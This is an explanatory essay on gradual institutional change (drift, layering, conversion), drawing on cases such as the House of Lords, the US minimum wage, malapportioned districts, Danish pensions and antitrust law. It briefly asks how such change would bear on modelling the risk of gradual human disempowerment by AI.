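# Institutional drift, layering and conversion: gradual change without an explicit decision, and what it means for AI risk

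## Institutions and the question of how they change

In political science, an institution is a lasting set of formal or informal rules that structures behaviour. Electoral systems, competition law and public pension schemes are institutions, and so is the custom that a minister who has misled parliament resigns. Historical institutionalists treat institutions as the legacy of past political struggles. For a long time they, like most students of institutions, mainly explained why institutions last. Since the early 2000s some of them, above all Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen, James Mahoney and Jacob Hacker, have argued that institutions can also change a great deal while their formal rules stay in place or legislators only add to them. They call the main types of such change drift, layering and conversion.

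### Rule, enactment and effect

Whether an institution has changed depends on which part of it one looks at: the rule, its enactment or its effect. On a village street with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, the rule is the limit shown on the sign and the law behind it. The enactment is how officials apply that rule: whether the police patrol the street, whether they stop a driver at 32 or only at 40, and which excuses a magistrate accepts. The effect is how fast people drive and how safely a child can cross. The council can change the effect by setting a different limit, and the police can change it under the same limit by staying away. The effect can also change when neither of them does anything differently. If a warehouse opens nearby and lorries begin to use the street, crossing becomes more dangerous even though the limit and the patrols are the same.

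In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) draws much the same distinction for social insurance. A welfare state pools risks such as unemployment and illness, and he argues that the extent of this pooling can change in three ways. Legislators may rewrite the rules on eligibility and benefits. Administrators and providers may carry out the existing rules differently. Or the risks themselves may grow or change, so that the same rules, carried out in the same way, cover less of what threatens a household's income. He objected that nearly all earlier researchers on welfare cuts had studied only the changes made by legislators.

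*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) gives several reasons why enactment does not simply follow the rule. Nobody can write a rule precise enough for every case, and drafters cannot foresee every situation in which later officials will apply it. Rules also rest on unwritten shared understandings, which may shift. The people who enforce a rule are often not the people who designed it. For example, a law may grant unemployment benefit only to those "actively seeking work", but the official handling a claim has to decide what counts as seeking. Mahoney and Thelen regard this kind of ambiguity as permanent, because institutions allocate resources, and people with opposed interests will keep fighting over readings that affect their money or power. Some other theorists expected the ambiguity to fade as actors formalised their rules.

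### Lock-in and rupture

The older account of institutions has two parts. The first is path dependence, the idea that an early choice makes later departures from it harder and harder to make. Paul Pierson's work on the welfare state, as Hacker summarises it, shows how this can happen. A government that creates a pension scheme gives large benefits to identifiable people and spreads the cost thinly over everybody else. Cutting the scheme would therefore impose large losses on those people in return for gains that everybody else would barely notice. Meanwhile, the beneficiaries have organised, and workers have planned their retirement around the promised pensions. Pierson compared Britain and the United States in a 1994 book and concluded that conservatives had left the basic structure of social policy comparatively stable.

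The second part, the critical juncture, explains how institutions change at all when they are so hard to move. A critical juncture is a short period in which the usual constraints ease and the choices of a few actors can set a new path. Typical examples are war, revolution and economic collapse. On this view, history consists of long stretches of continuity separated by brief openings for change, a pattern that political scientists call punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in evolutionary biology.

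Rival schools start from other premises but also struggle to explain how institutions change from within. Rational-choice theorists often define an institution as an equilibrium, in which each person's behaviour is the best response to everyone else's. Nobody then has a reason to depart from it, so change has to come from outside. Many sociologists see institutions as scripts that people follow without reflection, which makes it hard to explain where a new script would come from. Mahoney and Thelen attribute part of this difficulty to definitions, because nearly everyone defines institutions as persistent, and a theory that starts from that definition will explain persistence better than change.

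The older account still has some value. Hacker accepts that most American social programmes withstood the attacks on them, but he disagrees with Pierson about whether a stable programme means stable protection. The older account also does not allow for change that accumulates during long quiet periods. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in the *Introduction* to a volume on rich democracies, write that scholars therefore understate how much has changed, or treat every change as a minor adjustment that helps an existing system survive. The length of the period studied also matters, because what look like small amendments over ten years may add up to a different institution over a hundred.

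### The House of Lords

Mahoney and Thelen open with such a case. The upper chamber of the British Parliament began to take shape in the thirteenth century, out of consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners, and by the early nineteenth century it was a hereditary assembly at the centre of politics. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, was committed to getting rid of it. On the older account, the Lords should either have survived the arrival of democracy more or less intact or been removed at some critical juncture. Labour had repeated chances to abolish the chamber during the twentieth century and did not take them.

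Instead, governments of different parties passed a series of partial reforms. In 1911 a Liberal government curtailed the chamber's powers; today its members can amend legislation from the elected House of Commons but not block it, according to The Week's *Britain ousts hereditary peers from House of Lords*. In 1958 a Conservative government added life peerages, seats that the government of the day awards and that heirs do not inherit. Life peers now make up the vast majority of the chamber's more than 800 members, according to the Associated Press report *Lords a-leaving* in the Los Angeles Times (2026).

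The third step removed most of the hereditary members. Mahoney and Thelen date it to 2000, but the law took effect on 11 November 1999, when 667 hereditary peers lost their membership, as Politics.co.uk records in *House of Lords Act 1999*. Tony Blair's Labour government let 92 stay temporarily to avoid a rebellion in the Lords. When one of the 92 left, a by-election filled the place. The temporary measure lasted more than a quarter of a century, as Cowan (2026) points out in *Hereditary peers have left the Lords for the last time*, written for the Electoral Reform Society, a campaign group.

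Parliament has since ended the exception. The operative section of the *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* is a single sentence that removes it from the 1999 Act, and it came into force on 29 April 2026. This was not an entirely clean break, because ministers got the bill through by offering additional life peerages to the opposition and to the crossbenchers, who belong to no party. The House of Lords Library lists 85 hereditary members on the day the bill completed its final stages in the Lords. Of these, 29 have received life peerages, three announced in December 2025 and 26 in May 2026. About a third therefore kept or regained a seat by the route that a Conservative government had opened in 1958.

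Mahoney and Thelen conclude that small steps can add up to a transformation. They even say that the House of Lords, once a bastion of traditional interests, became a champion of individual rights. Their evidence that it became such a champion is one 2006 article in *The Economist*, which is thin support for a claim about effects. A record of how the Lords voted on civil liberties over several decades would be better. But the change in the chamber's composition and powers is beyond dispute, and no single date accounts for it.

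Each step in the story, however, was an Act of Parliament, with a date, a responsible government and a vote. Nobody voted on the overall result, and the ministers of 1911 and 1958 did not choose the chamber of 2026. But because every step was decided, the Lords are an example only of gradual change, which is different from change without a decision.

### From scattered terms to a typology

The vocabulary for these processes developed over several years. Eric Schickler's 2001 book on the development of the United States Congress used "layering" for reformers adding new institutions because they cannot dismantle the old ones. In a 2003 essay, Thelen described conversion as the redirection of existing institutions to new purposes. Hacker adopted both terms a year later and added drift and "revision", the open reform or abolition that scholars already studied. His contribution was to treat the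 four as alternatives. Opponents of a popular programme who cannot repeal it may still be able to let it decay, redirect it to other purposes, or create a new programme alongside it.

In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), an edited volume that includes a chapter by Hacker on drift, Streeck and Thelen extended the list from social policy to political economy in general. The list now had five types: displacement, layering, drift, conversion and exhaustion. Mahoney and Thelen (2010) kept the first four and added a theory of when each one occurs. Hacker, who had earlier set out to correct Pierson's account of stable welfare states, wrote *Drift and conversion* (2015) with Pierson and Thelen. It narrowed the focus to the two types in which the text of the rule does not change.

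Exhaustion has dropped out of the typology of gradual change. *Liberalization by Exhaustion*, a study of the German welfare state and vocational training system, keeps the term for a process in which an institution overextends its own resources and so sets off negative feedback. It argues that this process turned a consensual relationship between the German state, employers and unions into a conflictual one. Drift begins with a change in surrounding conditions, whereas exhaustion results from an institution operating as it was meant to. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice, since a pension scheme can run short of money both because it promised too much and because people live longer.

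Displacement stayed on the list, but its meaning changed. The blog summary *Characterising institutional change* (2011) reports that in the 2005 version, displacement meant that long-standing but subordinate institutions slowly gained on the dominant ones. The example was the liberalisation of markets in the 1980s, which drew on existing liberal arrangements. Mahoney and Thelen define displacement more broadly, as the removal of existing rules and the introduction of new ones, which can happen slowly or through a revolution. In the slow form, new institutions compete with old ones, and people who did badly under the old rules often introduce them. Mahoney and Thelen's example is market institutions in China and Cuba. As more people switch to the market, the state-controlled arrangements lose ground, and this can begin without anyone repealing the old rules.

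Mahoney and Thelen separate their four modes by what happens to the old rules and whether anyone introduces new ones:

| What happens | Displacement | Layering | Drift | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors remove the old rules | Yes | No | No | No |
| Actors neglect the old rules | – | No | Yes | No |
| The old rules differ in impact or enactment | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Actors bring in new rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |

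In displacement, actors replace old rules with new ones, at once or gradually. In layering, they add new rules on top of or beside the old ones, which changes how the old ones work. In drift, the rule stays the same but its effect changes, because conditions change and nobody updates the rule. In conversion, the rule also stays the same, but actors reinterpret it or redirect it to new purposes. On the village street, lowering the limit would be displacement, and exempting delivery vans would be layering. The lorries from the warehouse cause drift. It would be conversion if the police began to use the limit mainly as a pretext for searching cars.

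The table's third row combines impact and enactment, even though the difference between them is what distinguishes drift from conversion. The lorries change the effect of the limit while the police do what they always did, whereas the searches are a change in enactment. With these merged, only the row on neglect separates drift from conversion. The "No" for layering in the third row is also odd, because Mahoney and Thelen define layering by how additions change the way the original rules work. The table is probably best read as recording where a change starts, which is how they introduce it, and not its later consequences.

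### Is there a decision to find?

Drift seems to be the mode that comes closest to change without a decision, but definitions of it differ. *Three routes to pension reform* (2012) presents Hacker's concept as covering cases where consequences change "without the occurrence of any deliberate decisions". In 2015, Hacker and colleagues applied the term to rules that are "deliberately held in place" while their context shifts. Hacker had allowed for both in a 2004 article, writing that drift may be wholly inadvertent but that much of it results from deliberate efforts to stop legislators from adjusting a programme.

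The choice between them affects how analysts estimate risks. An event-based risk model calculates the probability of a harm from sequences or combinations of discrete events, such as the failure of a valve and then of its backup. To model a political harm this way, an analyst would look for decision events, meaning dated choices by identifiable actors that change the probability of the outcome. The history of the Lords includes several. When a rule loses its effect because nobody revisits it, there may be no such events, or there may be a series of refusals to act, such as a committee chair never putting a bill to a vote.

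Some researchers now worry about gradual disempowerment. They hypothesize that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation, without a coup or a single catastrophe. Elections, courts and competition law might all still formally exist. If AI weakened institutions by drift, layering or conversion, would there be a decision event for a risk analyst to model?

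## Drift: unchanged rules with changed effects

Drift usually begins with a rule that suits its time. Legislators set a benefit as a fixed sum of money, or draw constituencies to match where people live. Then prices rise, or people move from the countryside to cities, and nobody updates the rule. Eventually people notice that they are gaining or losing as a result, and they start to defend the old rule or look for a way around it.

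A short formula covers everything up to that last step:

E = f(R, x)

The effect E of a rule R depends on the surrounding conditions x, so E = f(R, x). The function f describes how the rule and the conditions combine, including how officials apply the rule. Legislators who reform an institution change R. In drift, R and f stay the same while x changes from x₀ to x₁, so the effect changes from f(R, x₀) to f(R, x₁). An update is a new rule R′ that restores the earlier effect, so that f(R′, x₁) = f(R, x₀).

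Some rules hardly drift, because their effect does not depend on anything that changes much. If the price of a bottle of whisky rises from $10 to $40, a 5% sales tax still takes 5% of the price. But a flat tax of $2 a bottle falls from 20% of the price to 5% unless the legislature raises it.

### The federal minimum wage

The US federal minimum wage is the easiest case to calculate, because R is a single number and the condition that matters most is the price level. According to La Nación's *Es oficial*, the rate has been $7.25 an hour since 24 July 2009, and Congress last legislated on it in 2007. It was still $7.25 at the beginning of December 2026, according to The Week's *Can anyone live on $7.25 an hour?* (2026). The rate changes only when Congress acts. *The Minimum Wage*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, notes that Congress has raised it 22 times since 1938 and has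 never before gone this long without an increase.

In this case f is little more than a division. If P₀ is the consumer price index in July 2009 and P₁ is the index now, the purchasing power of the wage in 2009 dollars is

E = R × P₀ / P₁

The US consumer price index stood at 337.511 in October 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US Consumer Prices Rise 0.4% in October* (2026). Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times, quoted in The Week, writes that the minimum wage would now be $11.33 if it had kept up with inflation. That implies prices have risen by a factor of about 1.56, so $7.25 now buys what $4.64 did in 2009, or 36% less. The wage continues to lose value month by month. In October the index rose 0.2% before seasonal adjustment, which took roughly another cent and a half off what $7.25 would buy.

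The federal minimum wage has lost value before, falling 30% in real terms during the 1980s and 20% between the mid-1990s and 2007, and each time Congress eventually raised it. The law also lets employers pay tipped workers a base wage of $2.13 an hour, which has not changed since 1991 and has lost more than half its purchasing power, according to Common Dreams' *'A National Disgrace': 19 States to Raise Minimum Wage* (2025). If tips do not bring a worker up to $7.25 an hour, the employer must pay the difference, but the authorities find this hard to enforce.

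The size of the drift in the minimum wage depends on the measure and the starting year. The 36% figure is the loss of purchasing power since 2009. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities also compares the minimum with the average pay of factory and other non-managerial workers, and finds that it fell from around half of that average in the late 1960s to roughly a quarter now. Restoring the 2009 purchasing power would require a minimum of $11.33, and restoring the 1960s ratio about $14.50. Senator Chris Murphy's proposal that large employers pay $25 within five years goes well beyond either figure, so it would be a new policy rather than an update.

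A third possible measure is how many people the federal minimum still affects. In 1979, 13% of hourly workers earned the minimum or less. In 2024 about 1% did, including people who earned less than the minimum, many of them in jobs with tips. Michael Saltsman, writing in the Wall Street Journal, calls the $7.25 minimum irrelevant because only about 0.1% of hourly workers are paid exactly that. He has a point that a small federal rise would now do little, but we would also expect few people to earn the minimum after years of drift. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities attributes the decline partly to the falling value of the federal rate and partly to the spread of higher state rates.

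The people who lost by the drift have responded mainly through those state rates. Congress has repeatedly rejected attempts to raise the federal rate, while 22 states and 66 cities and counties are raising their own minimums in 2026, as CBS News' *Is your state raising its minimum wage in 2026?* (2026) reports. They can because the federal rate is only a floor. The drift therefore mainly affects the 20 states without a higher rate of their own, where about 129 million people live.

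### Voting districts in Tennessee and Japan

Electoral districts drift when voters move but the district boundaries stay the same. R is the allocation of seats, x is where voters live, and E is the weight of a vote. If a district with 10,000 voters and a district with 50,000 voters each elect one member, a vote in the smaller district has five times the weight.

Tennessee's constitution required the legislature to reapportion its seats every ten years according to the number of qualified voters. The legislature did so in 1901, but every reapportionment bill over the next sixty years failed. During that time the state's population grew from about 2.0 to 3.6 million, with much of the growth in the cities. The justices' opinions in the US Supreme Court case *Baker v. Carr* (1962) describe the result. Districts with 37% of the voters elected 20 of the 33 state senators, and districts with 40%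 elected 63 of the 99 representatives. In the worst comparison, one vote in rural Moore County was worth 19 in Hamilton County, which contains Chattanooga.

The legislators who would have had to pass a new map owed their seats to the old one, and Tennessee's voters had no referendum to bypass them. The Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could hear complaints of this kind, and in 1964 it required states to give their legislative districts roughly equal populations, but it did not redraw the districts itself. By keeping the 1901 apportionment, the legislators were, strictly speaking, violating their constitutional duty to update it. The case also shows that a duty to update has little effect if the people who benefit from the drift have to carry it out.

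In Japan, the Diet did update the distribution of seats, but its changes were too small. When it allocated the seats of its lower house in 1947, the most under-represented district had about one and a half times as many people per seat as the most over-represented one. Millions of people then moved to the cities. Under the election law of 1950, the Diet was as a rule supposed to revise the seats every five years, after the census. It added some urban seats in 1964, but until 1986 it took none from the countryside, where the governing Liberal Democratic Party was strongest. By the general election of December 1972, the ratio between these extremes had reached 4.99 to 1.

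Japan's Supreme Court held in 1976 that this apportionment was unconstitutional, but it let the election result stand. In the upper house the ratio rose even higher, to 6.59 to 1 in 1992. In 2016 the Diet adopted a formula for dividing lower-house seats among the prefectures after each ten-year census, and first applied it in 2022. At the 2024 general election the highest ratio was about 2.06 to 1.

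### Risks that American social programmes ceased to cover

A price index or a census measures x fairly well in these cases, but the conditions Hacker studied in his 2004 article on American social policy are harder to count. He used the term "risk privatization" for the way largely intact programmes came to protect people less, because families now had to bear alone the risks that governments, employers or large insurance pools had once spread across many people.

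Much of his argument concerns changes in work and family life. The earnings of less skilled men began to fall after 1973, and unemployment increasingly meant losing a job permanently rather than temporarily. Divorce, single parenthood and two-earner families became more common. Two earners can support each other through a crisis, but they also have two jobs to lose. Legislators had designed the main programmes for a time when the chief danger to a family was that its male breadwinner would stop earning.

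Hacker and Nigar Nargis measured the change in risk using a long-running American survey that followed the incomes of the same families. The variance of family income over time more than doubled between 1974 and 1998, and at its peak in the mid-1990s it was about five times as high as in the early 1970s. Hacker described these findings as preliminary. He also compared how much taxes and benefits reduced income inequality in the United States and twelve other rich countries. In the other countries, this reduction grew by an average of 10% over the period for which he had data. In the United States, it shrank slightly between 1986 and 1997, although inequality before taxes and benefits had risen sharply.

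Health insurance was Hacker's main example. Most working-age Americans relied on cover from an employer, which the government supports through tax relief. Between 1979 and 1998 the share of workers with insurance from their own employer fell from 66% to 54%. Among the lowest-paid fifth it fell from almost 42% to just over 26%. Congress and the states extended public insurance to more poor people and children, but he judged that this made up for only part of the loss, and about 43 million people had no insurance. Medicare, the public programme for older people, remained in place and popular, but medical costs rose so fast that its beneficiaries were spending a larger share of their income on care than when Congress created it in 1965.

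Medicare is the clearest case of drift among these findings, because its rules changed little while the cost of illness rose. The figures on employers' cover are more mixed. Employers help carry out this part of American social policy, so when they drop their insurance plans they change the enactment, which belongs to f, as well as the surroundings. Hacker called the decline of private health insurance a case of both drift and conversion, so the fall from 66% to 54% does not measure drift alone. He attributed the replacement of guaranteed company pensions by individual investment accounts mostly to conversion and partly to new tax breaks. His broader claim about stable programmes does not depend on how one divides the decline in insurance between drift and conversion.

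### Neglect, blocking and indexation

Legislators may fail to update a rule because they neglect it or because somebody stops them. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) describes both cases. Policymakers may give priority to other matters, or may not find enough allies to pass a revision. Alternatively, the people who gain from the drift may block an update at veto points, the places in the political process where an actor can stop a change. Galvin and Hacker point out that inaction does not preserve the status quo in either case.

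A neglected rule can come to block reform. In 1974 Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, or ERISA, mainly to regulate company pensions. A clause that almost nobody noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer paid the medical claims directly. Most employers were buying cover from insurers, who pooled the risks of many firms. After the law passed, large companies rushed to finance their own plans, partly to escape state regulation and partly to avoid sharing the costs of other firms' sicker workers. Small firms and people with chronic illnesses found insurance harder to get. By then, attempts to extend health cover came mainly from the states, which could not regulate these plans.

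The companies now had a stake in the exemption, and in 1976 large employers founded the ERISA Industry Committee, which lobbied to keep it. They did not need any new legislation. Hacker calls this a textbook example of drift that politics sustains. It also shows how the last step in the sequence can feed back into an earlier one, since the companies that gained from the drift then prevented the update.

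The evidence for blocking is strongest where a proposal had enough support to pass but somebody stopped it. Bills to reform American labour law had majorities in both houses of Congress in 1992 and 1994, but opponents blocked them with a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators prevent a vote. The Family and Medical Leave Act became law in 1993, after opponents had weakened it for more than a decade and President George H. W. Bush had vetoed it twice. A veto could count as a decision event because it has a date and an author.

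Hacker argues that a political system with many veto points both helps and hurts the defenders of social programmes. American conservatives since the late 1970s have wanted both to cut existing programmes and to prevent new or updated ones. Because power is divided between Congress, the president and the states, cuts were difficult but new programmes and updates were easy to block. Blocking is also less visible than repeal, because voters can only hold someone responsible for it by comparing their situation with what it would have been if the update had passed.

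Indexation prevents drift by making R itself respond to x. Suppose that Congress had written in 2009 that the minimum wage should rise with the consumer price index. The rule would then be a formula:

R = 7.25 × P₁ / P₀

Substituting this into the equation for purchasing power cancels the price terms, so E stays at $7.25 in 2009 dollars however much prices rise. The legal rate would now be about $11.33 without another vote. Indexation also changes who benefits when Congress does nothing. Employers who want a lower minimum would have to persuade Congress to pass a law, and the veto points that now protect them would make that harder.

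A formula protects a rule only against changes in the conditions it includes. A minimum wage that follows prices would still fall behind typical pay if other wages rose faster than prices. Someone also has to measure the quantity the formula uses. Because of a government shutdown, the United States has no consumer price data for October 2025, so the Labor Department could not publish an annual inflation rate for October 2026, according to CBS News' *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows* (2026). Japan's seat formula works much like a price index, since the census supplies the one quantity it needs. But no index tracks how families live or how companies organise work, so legislators could not have protected American social policy from all the changes Hacker describes.

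### How losers respond

Earlier research mostly studied those who gain from drift and keep it going. Galvin and Hacker asked what those who lose from it do. They expected organisations built around a policy to adapt or disappear as it stopped working for them, and new groups to form around the people it now failed. Both the old organisations and the new groups would have to work around the old rule, which was still in force, by turning to the states, the courts or government agencies. The second-best solutions they found there would create new problems.

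The authors examined four areas of American policy since the mid-twentieth century, all with large and long-lasting drift. The areas differed in whether the policy had come to do less (contraction) or more (expansion), and in whether Congress had eventually passed a major reform or left the stalemate in place.

| | Major reform | Continuing stalemate |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction | Health care | Labour law |
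| Expansion | Welfare | Disability insurance |

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs relations between unions and private employers, and Congress last revised it in 1959. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1940s, but 6.4% did in 2018. States can set a higher minimum wage than the federal one, but they cannot update labor relations law in the same way, because the Supreme Court has read the Act as ruling out most state regulation of relations between unions and private employers. Campaigners have instead obtained state employment laws, which give individual workers rights without a union. New organisations represent farm workers, domestic workers and others whom the Act leaves out or whom unions find hard to organise, and one union funded a campaign for a $15 minimum wage among workers who were mostly not its members. These solutions can work against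 each other. Some economists argue that workers have less reason to join a union if the law gives them for free what the union would have bargained for.

In health care, drift eventually hurt some of those who had benefited from it. Between 2000 and 2007 the share of workers with insurance from their employer fell by almost ten percentage points. Commercial insurers were losing business as small firms dropped their cover and large ones financed their own plans, and hospitals were treating more patients who could not pay. Some campaigners wanted public insurance for everyone, which alarmed the industry enough that it considered a compromise. Massachusetts had achieved nearly universal cover by requiring individuals to obtain insurance. Federal law probably ruled out requiring employers to provide it. When the Democrats won control of Washington, parts of the industry worked with them on the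 Affordable Care Act of 2010, which added to employment-based insurance rather than replacing it.

Welfare drifted in the other direction. Congress set up a small programme in 1935 to support single mothers at home. The number of families receiving assistance more than tripled between 1962 and 1982, and by 1995 had reached five times the 1962 figure. Migration to the cities, the loss of unskilled jobs there, changes in marriage and a movement for welfare rights contributed. For forty years Democratic majorities in the House of Representatives could prevent deep cuts, and politicians hesitated to penalise parents who did not work because their children would suffer too. The main welfare rights organisation went bankrupt in 1975. Conservative family groups entered the debate, and by President Clinton's first term 43 states had federal permission to depart from the national rules. Their experiments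 with time limits and work requirements became models for the reform that replaced the programme in 1996.

Disability insurance fits less well. Congress created the programme in 1956 for workers whose condition doctors could verify with objective tests. The share of people receiving it rose from 0.18% in 1957 to 4.7% in 2016. (The paper's text describes this as a share of the workforce, but its chart describes it as a share of adults.) An ageing workforce and more women in paid jobs explain part of the increase. But a 1984 Act also made it harder to end benefits and required new standards of assessment, and sympathetic officials interpreted the eligibility rules more generously. Such changes affect R and f, so the increase is not a pure example of drift. The politics also differed, because the programme's supporters multiplied while the business groups that had opposed it largely lost interest.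 Some disability campaigners and advocates of small government did form an alliance for equal access to work, and in 1990 Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, which left the insurance programme unchanged. The two laws rest on different ideas of disability, and some employers have argued in court that a person who receives benefits for being unable to work cannot also demand adjustments at work.

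Galvin and Hacker conclude that drift both mobilises people and limits what they can do. They found a weaker version of this pattern in housing. Lenders treated women as poor credit risks even as more women earned their own incomes. Women's groups campaigned against the practice, and Congress banned it in 1974 after a shorter period of drift.

The evidence that drift limits the options is stronger than the evidence that it prompts new responses, such as the formation of interest groups. All the cases involve drift, so there is no comparison with a policy that legislators kept up to date, and new interest groups would probably have appeared in most areas of American politics over half a century anyway. The authors accept that many other causes were at work and that drift does not produce these responses automatically. Their evidence that drift limits the options is more specific, because they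 can often trace a particular choice back to the old rule. For example, federal law helps to explain why Massachusetts placed its insurance requirement on individuals, and the exclusions in a 1935 statute help to explain which workers the new labour groups set out to organise.

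## Layering and conversion: added rules and repurposed rules

A rule can drift without anyone changing what they do, but layering and conversion, as Galvin and Hacker point out, require somebody to act. In layering, legislators, employers or unions add a new rule beside the old one, while in conversion, officials and judges begin to interpret the old rule differently. This makes decisions easier to find, because an added rule usually has a date and a new interpretation often has an author. It is harder to tell which of these acts, if any, transformed the old institution.

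### How an addition weakens the rule beside it

Mahoney and Thelen observe that the defenders of an institution are often strong enough to protect its original rules but too weak to block amendments and supplements. For example, Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but not from adding voluntary supplementary pensions, which conservatives hoped would grow in the long run.

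An addition can draw away the old scheme's users, money or political support. If people who leave for something better take their contributions with them, the old scheme has less to spend on those who stay. People who no longer depend on a service also have less reason to vote for the taxes that pay for it, or to complain when it gets worse. Each loss can worsen the others, since a poorer service drives out more users. But an addition need not cause all of them. A voluntary top-up to a public pension takes no contributions from the public scheme, so the main danger is that higher earners will stop caring about it.

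### Occupational pensions in Denmark

By the mid-1950s Denmark, Sweden and Finland all guaranteed every citizen a pension. The next question was whether the state should also provide pensions that rose with earnings, and *Three routes to pension reform* compares the three countries' answers. In 1959 Sweden adopted a system that gave people on average incomes 65 to 70% of their previous pay. Finland followed in 1961 with a target of 60% of final pay after 40 years of work.

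In 1964, Denmark's Social Democrats proposed a supplementary pension, known as ATP, whose amount depended only on how many years a person had worked. In 1966–67 they tried to introduce a Swedish-style scheme that linked pensions to earnings. All the other parties opposed it, and the trade union confederation was ambivalent, because the link to earnings would preserve the inequalities of the labour market.

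Danish politicians focused instead on improving the national pension, which came to pay up to 50% of the average net wage. ATP added about 5 to 10%. Together they more or less met the needs of low-paid workers, but a flat amount replaces a smaller share of a higher earner's income. A pension worth half the average wage replaces three-quarters of the income of someone who earned two-thirds of the average, but only a quarter of the income of someone who earned double the average. Better-paid employees therefore turned to occupational pensions, which they got through their jobs.

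The comparison with Denmark's neighbours supports this explanation. Finland's statutory pensions had no ceiling, which left almost no room for collective occupational schemes to expand. Sweden's had one, and people who earned above it obtained occupational pensions to make up the difference.

The Danish state subsidised the new tier by letting savers deduct their contributions from their taxable income and by not taxing the interest. In the early 1980s interest rates were so high that some savers could expect pensions larger than their former wages. At a real return of 10%, roughly the rate when the government changed the rules, savings grow almost sevenfold in twenty years. In 1982 Anker Jørgensen's Social Democratic minority government proposed to tax the interest, failed to find a majority and resigned. The centre-right coalition that replaced it introduced the tax, which its parties had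 previously rejected.

Unions then spread occupational pensions through collective bargaining. The government tried to limit pay rises between 1985 and 1987, so unions looked for other benefits to win for their members. Pressure from the metalworkers' union and others led to decentralised negotiations in 1987. Individual unions could agree pensions for their own members only, which also gave workers a reason to join a union.

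A committee of government, employers and unions published a report of almost 1,000 pages in 1988, but no reform immediately followed. The unions wanted one central fund, which a majority in parliament opposed, and surveys found that union members preferred higher pay and shorter hours. The breakthrough came in the 1991 wage negotiations. The metalworkers led the way, and the other unions usually tried to copy their agreements.

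Agreements of this kind can change what a public pension does without amending it. Part of the Danish national pension is universal, and part depends on the pensioner's other income, including other pensions. Let B be the universal part, S₀ the full income-tested supplement, y the occupational pension and t the rate at which the supplement falls as y rises. In a simple version of such a scheme, the state pays

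P = B + max(0, S₀ − t × y)

Suppose B is 100, S₀ is 60 and t is 0.3. A pensioner with no occupational pension receives 160 from the state. One with an occupational pension of 100 receives 130, and one with 200 or more receives only the universal 100. As more people retire with occupational pensions, the supplement changes from something most pensioners receive into help for a poorer minority, although its rule has not changed.

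*Three routes to pension reform* classifies the Danish case as drift, but layering seems the better description because so much of the change came from new rules: the ATP law, the tax rules and the collective agreements. If the institution is the Danish pension system as a whole, employers and unions layered a new tier onto it. Drift is a reasonable label if the institution is the national pension alone, because occupational pensions are then part of the surrounding conditions.

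The Danish evidence is stronger for a change in the mix of pensions than for a loss of support for the public pension. Politicians improved the national pension in the same decades that better-paid employees acquired occupational pensions. The conservative hope that supplements would eventually undermine public schemes may have been justified elsewhere, but the Danish evidence does not confirm it.

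### School vouchers

A school voucher is a public grant that parents can spend at a school of their choice, often a private one. Mahoney and Thelen expect that adding vouchers to an existing school system, without changing anything else, will over time disrupt neighbourhood schools and the local taxes that finance them. They do not test this prediction, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

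Suppose a school has 400 pupils and receives $10,000 for each, or $4 million in all. It spends $2.4 million on things it cannot easily reduce during the year, such as the building and most of the teachers, and $4,000 per pupil on everything else. If 40 pupils leave and their full funding goes with them, the school loses $400,000 in income but saves only $160,000. It has to find the other $240,000, about $670 for each of the 360 pupils who remain. If it does so by cutting teaching, more parents may move their children.

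The outcome depends on how legislators fund the vouchers. If each departing pupil took only $4,000 from the school's budget, the school would lose no more than it saved. If the legislature paid for vouchers from a separate fund, the school could have more to spend per pupil. The funding rule may therefore matter more to the old schools than the decision to offer vouchers.

### When an addition keeps the old institution alive

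Additions can also save an institution. The House of Lords would probably have been much easier to abolish if life peers had not been added to the hereditary ones. Mahoney and Thelen credit the successive reforms with allowing the chamber to survive.

In *Comment les institutions évoluent*, the French version of her 2003 essay, Thelen argues more generally that institutions often survive because people periodically renegotiate them, which keeps them compatible with new economic and political conditions. The US Supreme Court, for example, has kept its core powers, but the disputes it handles have changed. In the nineteenth century it dealt mainly with federalism, commercial disputes and occasionally presidential power. In the twentieth it became an important forum for disputes about minorities and individual freedoms.

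Whether an addition supports or undermines the old institution seems to depend largely on whether the two compete. Life peers did the same work as hereditary peers, in the same chamber, and made that chamber easier to defend. Private schools that accept vouchers compete with neighbourhood schools for pupils and money. A supplementary pension may reconcile higher earners to a modest public pension, or lead them to question paying for both.

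An addition may also grow until it becomes the main institution. This happened in Brazilian health care, according to a study by Tulia Falleti that Mahoney and Thelen summarise. Under authoritarian rule, Brazil had a fragmented and centralised health system. Campaigners for municipal health care worked their way into it and built local services on different principles. The regime unintentionally helped them by trying to extend its reach into the countryside. The campaigners' work laid the foundations for the universal, decentralised system that Brazil adopted years later, although that system can look like a product of the return to democracy.

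### How actors redirect an unchanged rule

Conversion repurposes a rule without anyone needing to add to its text. Hacker and colleagues give the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act, which the US Congress passed in 1890 to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of trade". Corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising was also in restraint of trade.

The Act's wording made this possible. The Economic Policy Institute's *Where are the employers?* describes it as a vague law that left the courts to decide whether it covered unions. The courts decided that it did, and they used this law against business trusts to penalise unions for half a century, until two Supreme Court decisions in 1940 and 1941, according to Andrias (2023), in *Beyond the Labor Exemption*.

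Such ambiguity often results from compromise, because parties that want different things can still agree on wording. It also allows later actors to reverse a conversion. The commerce clause of the US Constitution, whose text has not changed, gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Mahoney and Thelen describe how supporters of labour rights in the 1930s, and of civil rights in the 1960s, relied on broad readings of the clause. Since the 1990s, the Supreme Court has used a narrower reading to limit what Congress can legislate on.

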